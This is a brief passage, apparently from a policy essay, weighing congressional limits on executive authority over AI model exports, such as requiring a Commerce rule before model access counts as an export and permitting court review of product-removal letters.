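Congress could also pass limits on the executive without giving it any new power. It could say that letting someone use a model is not an export unless Commerce has published a rule saying it is, or it could let courts review letters that take a product off the market. These limits should appeal to anyone who thinks the June order was unnecessary. But if the closed session showed that officials had faced a real emergency, they would leave the next Commerce Secretary with fewer lawful ways to respond to another.
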